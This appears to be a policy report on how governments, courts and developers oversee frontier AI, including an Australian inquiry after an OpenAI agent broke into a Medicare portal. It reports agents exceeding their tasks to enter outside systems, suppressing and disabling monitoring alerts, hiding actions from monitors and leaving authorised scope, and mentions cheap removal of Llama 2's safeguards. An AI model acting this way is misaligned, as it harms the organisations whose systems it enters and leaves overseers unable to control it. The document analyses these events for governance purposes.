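Anyone in the EU can complain to their national data protection authority without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer. The authority usually passes a complaint about a large technology company to its counterpart in the country where the company has its European head office, often Ireland. Regulators can order the company to stop using personal data and can fine it up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

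In 2024 Meta told Europeans that it would soon train its AI on their public posts. On 6 June noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed complaints in 11 countries. Eight days later Meta paused the plan at the request of the Irish regulator, which had been discussing it with the company for months, so the complaints probably weren't the only reason. Meta started the training in May 2025 with a revised form for users who objected. By the standard applied to campaigners' demands, the pause counts as a change that Meta adopted but kept for slightly less than a year.

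Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop similar training in July 2024, with a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it didn't comply. Meta switched off some AI features in the country. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to object. Brazil has over 200 million people, and a smaller country might simply have lost the features.

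Privacy complaints can affect training, while most rules on sales do not. But they work only where personal data is involved, and a regulator can't use them to demand that a model be worse at hacking.

### Australia and the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

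The agent was an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to the Medicare portal. There it found that it could run commands on the server without a password, and it used this to read internal program files and settings. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

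| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach while reviewing old training and test runs |
| 20 August | Parliament sets up a joint committee on AI, before the government knows of the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia, which runs the portal, notices the email |
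| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers the committee's questions |
| 12 October | The committee sends early advice to the prime minister |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for a regulator and mandatory reporting |
| By 24 November | The committee publishes its final report |

The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of similar incidents.

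#### What the committee could compel

The Australian constitution gives each house of parliament the power to demand evidence. Parliament of Australia's *The Senate's Power to Obtain Evidence* describes this power as having no known legal limits. A committee can summon witnesses and documents only if it has been given the power to do so, according to Parliament of Australia's *General committee provisions*. Committees rarely use this power, because most people accept an invitation to give evidence.

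In practice, the Senate's power to summon witnesses depends on where they are. According to a Parliament of Australia guide to Senate procedure, the Senate can summon foreigners while they are in the country, as well as companies with foreign parents, but it would be unfair to summon a witness who is overseas or punish one for refusing. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Altman declined to attend the October hearing. *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that he and Amodei had also planned to miss a Senate inquiry, although Anthropic asked for another date. Kwon flew in from the United States.

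The Senate can punish contempt with up to six months in prison or a fine of up to A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 (about US$17,000) for a company. The maximum for a company is even less than the maximum under South Korea's AI law. Evidence given to Parliament also has strong legal protection, so prosecutors could not use Kwon's answers against him in court. These limits make this kind of hearing a poor way to impose a penalty, though it works well for getting a public explanation.

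#### What has followed

Kwon announced that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, with an alarm that goes off if they misuse the internet. OpenAI has also promised to notify victims before it fully understands an incident. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, after taking four weeks or more over Medicare. The faster notice is some evidence of a real change. Australia's demands were not the only cause, because the break-in at Hugging Face had already put OpenAI under pressure to improve its monitoring.

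The committee's early advice asked the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee also wanted security agencies to see new models early, as a condition of allowing companies to train them in Australia. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports an accusation that the government had vetted the inquiry's letter.

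On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate government review. He promised mandatory incident reporting and a regulator that could impose "significant penalties", in a bill planned for 2027 (CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks AI incidents. The government is also looking at a new offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct. It did not publish the review's findings.

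The committee's final report has 46 recommendations, none of which changes the law. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Developers that train models elsewhere might meet the same requirements through testing institutes in other countries, which matters because Australia has little leverage over a company that trains nothing there. But Australia has something to offer, because AI companies want to train models there and have asked for looser copyright rules, which the government has refused.

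OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches. Until such a law passes, they decide for themselves whether to tell Australia about a breach.

Canada got a promise from OpenAI more quickly. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier without telling the police. Canadian ministers called company representatives to Ottawa, and within days OpenAI promised to refer more accounts to the police and to give Canadian officers a direct contact. Ministers had no new law to threaten the company with, but they could point to a short chain of events between the ban and the shooting, and the public was very angry.

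### Suing from abroad

A foreign claimant can sue at home or in the United States. A court at home is easier to reach, but it may have no authority over what happened in an American data centre. Getty Images sued the image company Stability AI in London, but in 2025 it dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in favour of GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, finding that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. The ruling was open to appeal.

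If a developer has no property in the claimant's country, the claimant may need an American court to enforce the judgment. American courts often enforce foreign awards of money, but they are much less willing to enforce orders to change a product. A 2010 federal law stops them from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American protections for free speech.

Suing in the United States avoids that problem. Relatives of several Tumbler Ridge victims sued OpenAI in San Francisco in 2026. They may also hope for more money there, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering at less than C$500,000. But an American judge can dismiss a case that would be better heard in another country, and the Supreme Court held in 1981 that a foreign claimant's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American claimant's choice.

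People abroad can also be excluded from compensation that Americans win. The Bartz settlement over Anthropic's copying of books covered only works registered with the US Copyright Office within set deadlines. Many authors abroad had never registered because their own countries don't require it. They received nothing for the same copying.

### Partners in the United States

Allies in the United States can help people abroad who have no case of their own. US federal law lets people involved in foreign proceedings ask an American court to order a company in its district to hand over evidence. A claimant in Kenya could in principle use this law to get documents from OpenAI, but would need American lawyers and probably a charity to pay them.

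People abroad can also use publicity, which takes fewer resources. In January 2023 the American magazine *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, so that its models could learn to avoid such text. In July, four former workers petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate. The case is close to Keck and Sikkink's pattern, because foreign attention made the complaint harder to ignore in Kenya. But the contractor that employed them had already ended its work for OpenAI, and neither the report nor the petition is known to have changed anything at OpenAI.

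The OECD's guidelines for multinational companies also provide a little-used complaints procedure. Countries that follow the guidelines, including the United States, must have an office that hears complaints about their companies' conduct abroad. The office can offer mediation, which the company may refuse.

### The United Nations and the AI summits

UN talks on AI include countries that have neither a developer nor a market large enough to put pressure on one. Most of these countries have been absent from other talks. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, had joined none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance.

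In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities every year. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but is not supposed to tell developers how to respond. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments, companies and others that can publish a summary of the discussion. Sessions are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can bind a developer. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

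The Security Council has more formal power. It can impose duties on every member state, as it did in 2004 when it required them to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. A similar resolution could require governments to control frontier developers, but the United States and China, which host nearly all of those developers, could each veto it. Altman and Amodei warned the Council of the dangers of AI in a briefing on 23 September 2026. No binding measure is known to have followed.

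At the AI summits, governments have asked companies for voluntary commitments. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish plans for managing severe risks. The requests were milder at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models better in more languages and cultural settings. That would help people whose languages the models handle badly, but it doesn't limit what the companies may train. About 90 countries endorsed a declaration, which is also voluntary.

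The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024. The treaty creates obligations for governments that ratify it, and lets each choose how to apply its principles to private companies. The United States signed that year, but signing alone does not bind a country to the treaty's duties.

### What people in other countries want

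The Pew Research Center surveyed adults in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. A median of 34% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, while 16% were more excited than concerned. A median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Many people outside the United States would therefore prefer to have AI regulated by the EU, which has less control over the leading developers than the US government does.

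Concern about AI varies widely between countries. About half of Australians were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026, before the Medicare breach became public, the Australian polling firm JWS Research found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Seventy percent thought AI regulation was necessary, but only 43% considered existing laws adequate. People in emerging economies trusted AI more than people in rich countries did.

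Both surveys provide little evidence about the poorest countries. Pew included Kenya, Nigeria and India but no country that the World Bank classes as low-income, such as Ethiopia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Online surveys like KPMG's also tend to reach people who are younger, better educated and more urban than the general population, which may partly explain the optimism in emerging economies. Support for "regulation" also doesn't show whether someone in Lagos wants Anthropic to slow down or wants a cheaper version of Claude that works in Yoruba.

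### After the June 2026 cut-off

Foreign users had no part in making the June order that barred them from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The American government did not have to consult their governments, hear their objections or compensate them for lost work. Even philosophers who would give a say only to people bound by a decision might hesitate to deny these users one, because the order formally bound Anthropic but singled out foreigners for exclusion.

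Governments responded mainly by planning to depend less on American suppliers. The European Commission argued for buying more European technology. According to Piper Alderman, the Australian committee heard evidence that export controls and suppliers' decisions can cut off access even between close allies. The committee recommended building up domestic AI and helping Australians adapt open-weight models.

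Such an order does not affect an open-weight model that has already been downloaded, but many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, which some governments trust even less than the United States. It is unclear how many customers switched permanently, because Fable 5 was available again within three weeks.

Changing models doesn't end the dependence on data centres that American companies run abroad. A bank in Jakarta that ran an Indonesian model on rented American servers could still lose access to it because of a decision made in Washington.

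## Checking what remains in the developers' own hands

The US government can cut off a bank in Jakarta from an American model, but developers don't need its approval to train the next one. To find where state control stops, an assessor, such as an auditor, a journalist or a legislator's adviser, can ask of each decision who must approve it, who must be told about it and who could stop it. Each answer needs to include a named authority and a legal provision. For example, a developer that gives government testers access to a model has informed the government but has not asked its permission.

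### Four decisions

| Decision | Whose approval does the developer need? | Whom must it tell? | Who could stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start a training run | Nobody's | The European Commission, if the run will pass 10^25 FLOP and the model is for the EU market | A court, by injunction |
| Use a model internally | Nobody's | California, in periodic summaries of catastrophic risk | A court; the Commerce Department, probably only for foreign staff who handle the weights; perhaps the European Commission |
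| Publish the weights | Nobody's in the US or the EU | The public, in a report due by the day of release; the European Commission, if the model poses systemic risk | Before publication, a court and perhaps the Commerce Department; afterwards, nobody |
| Resume after an incident | Nobody's | Nobody about the restart, though some incidents need a report | A court, by injunction |

China makes companies register chatbots before offering them to the public, but its registration rule does not cover training or internal use either.

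The European duty to notify does not delay a training run, because the developer can continue while officials read the notice. Control over buildings and electricity also does little to check a run. The governor of Texas can hold up a new data centre, but a developer can start a run in an existing one without telling him.

California lets large developers send summaries of internal risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Staff can therefore use a new model for weeks before the state reads anything about it. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are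 necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the July attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

Duties to report an incident also depend on the developer noticing it. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI has said it learned of the July attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

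### How OpenAI and Anthropic stopped and restarted

OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some of their work after their agents got into other organisations' systems during tests. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Start (2026) | Developer | What it stopped | When it restarted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
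| After the July attack | OpenAI | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | Case by case, after checks |
| By August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | After two weeks |
| By August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| By August | Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | After several weeks, for the training environments |
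| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 1 October |
| Late September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No date given |
| November | Anthropic | Training of a new model | Delayed by at least six weeks |

OpenAI decided what evidence it needed before restarting its paused training run, and no one outside the company had to agree that the evidence was good enough. In August it said it would first run smaller training jobs, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

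The September pause began after a model in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its defences, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some internet connection, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and decided to train its frontier models without internet access. It resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it would restore access when better safeguards justified it, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that it didn't explain what those safeguards would be.

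METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that had examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, published their findings on 22 October. They had discovered several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes.

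OpenAI reported that the precautions caused significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that the new monitoring added 20% to the computing power used by the activity it watched. It also gave up a planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and on 18 November OpenAI cited it in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) as a model it was holding back. These sacrifices suggest that OpenAI took the danger seriously. Outsiders still can't judge whether two weeks was long enough, because they have not seen what OpenAI knew when it restarted.

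### California's request for a court order

On 16 November California Attorney General Rob Bonta asked a San Francisco court to intervene in how OpenAI tests its models. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the agents' attacks. Bonta wants the judge to order safe testing and development, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he calls unlawful.

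In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major developer had found. He added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the allegations.

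The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. SB 53 mainly lets the state collect fines for missing or broken disclosures, while a nuisance claim lets a judge order a company to end a danger. OpenAI's head office is in California, which makes it easier for a court there to supervise the company's research. But Bonta must persuade the judge that the testing is a nuisance, and the judge would have to decide what safe testing requires with no settled technical standard to go by.

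Even a quick order would come long after the event. Between the July attack and the lawsuit, OpenAI paused and restarted training twice and began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

### Promises that a developer can withdraw

Frontier developers publish safety policies that describe which abilities would make a model too dangerous to train or release without stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that these policies committed developers to halting development if dangerous abilities appeared before the safeguards were ready. The policies also included provisions for updating them, so a developer that promised to stop could usually revise that promise.

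Anthropic used that freedom on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy took effect. The earlier policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new version removed that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead. But developers that are only a few months apart may rarely have a significant lead, so Anthropic might not have to pause when competition is fiercest.

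Anthropic did not need a regulator's consent for the change. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its published safety plan only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic has since delayed a training run anyway. A developer can pause without having promised to, but if it made no promise, nobody can accuse it of breaking its word when it doesn't pause.

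OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of ability. In August the company concluded that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. The framework therefore applied to training, which most laws do not cover. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, and senior management can accept or reject its advice. OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. These reviews resemble licensing, but OpenAI decides whether to approve its own models.

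Like Anthropic, OpenAI keeps its own policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, separate from its legal compliance. In May it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how it meets its duties in California and the EU. In it, OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* is for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. It is therefore uncertain whether SB 53 lets California punish a breach of the stricter policy.

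Consumer protection law might still apply. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public of its safeguards but failed to follow its own internal policies. If he wins, developers could face penalties for breaking public promises, but they would be at less legal risk if they withdrew those promises first or kept them vague. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI published guidelines for safer reinforcement learning on 29 September but called one of their central ideas, a documented argument that a training run is safe, an "aspirational north star".

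### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Altman said evaluators would have "employee-like access". Both programmes have begun, on different terms.

Anthropic started with METR, an outside evaluator. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it explained that the public could not see all the evidence about its models because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so METR would examine the evidence and publish its conclusions. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design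 of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Earlier in October, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

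OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Most of the assignments are short or narrow:

- Apollo Research will have six people there for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their own controls during training, tests and internal use.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour, as it explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
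- METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has preliminarily agreed to test its monitoring as well.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and correct training runs.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. They may publish what they learn from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standard yet for such work and that the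 company expects to deepen the relationships.

These limits leave OpenAI some way short of Altman's pledge, but the agreements still have value. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly what its staff could not examine as an essential part of the agreement. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. The evaluators can also see models during training and internal use, which no American regulator is entitled to do.

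But nobody has announced that an evaluator may stop a run. Developers also choose their evaluators and can decline to renew an agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls all four evaluators good choices but thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

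Employees may be afraid to help the evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC story in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak. Evaluators depend on employees to learn what the written records omit.

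### Boards, owners and suppliers

A developer's board has the formal authority to dismiss its chief executive, but it cannot always make the decision last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and the staff forced it to take him back.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, can halt a release and is the closest thing the company has to an internal regulator. The company says the committee oversees its safety decisions, but it is not publicly known whether the committee ordered any of the pauses in 2026. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued over the company's move towards profit. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). The verdict did not settle whether the move was lawful, and Musk said he would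 appeal.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the directors. But Anthropic disclosed in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust can therefore resist an ordinary investor who wants faster growth, but it may not be able to resist nearly all the investors acting together.

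Founders hold most of the votes at Meta and at Google's parent company, and Musk controls SpaceXAI through SpaceX. Whether one of these developers pauses may depend on what one or two people think.

Cloud companies influence other AI developers as both shareholders and suppliers. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the restructuring in October 2025. According to court documents reported in March 2025, Google owned 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights or a board seat. Even without votes, a cloud company has influence because it can refuse to provide more computing power. It can also go to the government. Findings by Amazon's researchers led to the June order against Fable 5.

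Companies that supply computing power earn more when a developer trains and sells more, so they rarely have a reason to ask it to slow down. Google also makes competing models, so if it cut off Anthropic's computing power and cited safety, outsiders would have to consider whether it wanted to weaken a rival.

### When the developer publishes the weights

OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic could take Fable 5 offline, because both companies kept the weights. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withhold the model or take it offline, and it cannot monitor what people do with their copies or add new safeguards to them.

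Users can also remove the safeguards that come with an open-weight model. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed them from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. An assessor should therefore ask what an open-weight model could do after such changes, not only how it behaves at release. Once the weights are uploaded, a court, a regulator or the developer's own board can no longer prevent harm by stopping the model.

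Open-weight releases also limit how long other developers can keep abilities from the public by withholding a model. If open-weight models are still four to eight months behind closed ones, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025, a model with abilities similar to those OpenAI withheld in autumn 2026 could be free to download by mid-2027. A pause can still be useful if people use it to repair software that such a model could attack.

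Publishing weights also limits the power of developers and governments in ways that many people welcome. Researchers can study the model without the developer's permission, and customers cannot lose it because of a dispute in Washington. But this loss of control also means that nobody can recall the model.

### Why states lag behind

States depend on AI developers for the information needed to control them. California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and served an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Reuters reports that developers have often disclosed break-ins weeks or months after they happened,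 and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. OpenAI chose to report that an agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal, which is how Australia learned of it.

Governments also compete with developers for staff. If a government rules out people who have worked for a developer, as the White House reportedly did with Collin Burns, few experts remain. If it hires such people, the public may doubt their independence.

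Officials rely on the products too. During the June order, the government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 before everyone else. A model that can attack computer systems can often help defend them, so taking it away can harm national security.

California also depends on the AI industry for tax revenue. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report which found that AI had brought the state $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Budget projections indicate that the money helped turn a deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, so this dependence does not make enforcement impossible. It might still affect what the state asks for, since an order for safer testing would cost the state less revenue than an order to stop.

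The pace of development makes each of these problems worse. A legislature can write a sensible rule about tests before release and then learn that the most serious incidents happen during training. By the time officials have obtained the records of one model, the developer may be training its successor with different methods and safeguards.

### Power that states hold in reserve

A state may control more than its formal decisions suggest, because people adjust their conduct to what someone powerful might do. In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. The American government can investigate a developer, cancel its contracts or restrict access to its models, and Congress could pass a licensing law. An executive who wants to avoid these measures might pause training before anyone asks.

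OpenAI wrote that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* takes this as an admission that political pressure forced the company to act. Mowshowitz, by contrast, writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. Altman made his pledge 17 days before he signed the Accord, which complicates ITPro's reading, and the Accord has no penalties. California's lawsuit can't explain the agreements, because Transluce had announced its part three days before Bonta sued. Fear of stronger measures later could still have influenced OpenAI.

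The pauses are also ambiguous because OpenAI had its own reasons to stop agents from escaping. Bonta alleges that agents also broke into critical systems inside the company, and a business will usually fix a fault that endangers its own property, whatever the law requires. OpenAI also restarted its most advanced training within about two days of the California subpoena. It had added safeguards by then, but the investigation did not delay the restart.

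Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations. The California case might produce emails from July to September that show whether executives discussed regulators when they chose how long to pause. Researchers could also compare developers under different degrees of government pressure. If those with little to fear also cut off internet access during training, the threat of state action probably isn't the main cause. If OpenAI kept its costly monitoring for years after the investigations ended, that would suggest it valued the monitoring for its own sake. A quick return to the old methods would suggest it had changed them mainly because of the threat.

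No government is known to have ordered a developer to stop a training run that the developer wanted to continue, which would be the clearest test of state control over training. The argument that governments control developers through powers held in reserve is therefore more convincing for released models, which the United States has shown it can have withdrawn within hours, than for training. Developers have less reason to fear intervention in a training run because officials may not know about it until it has finished.
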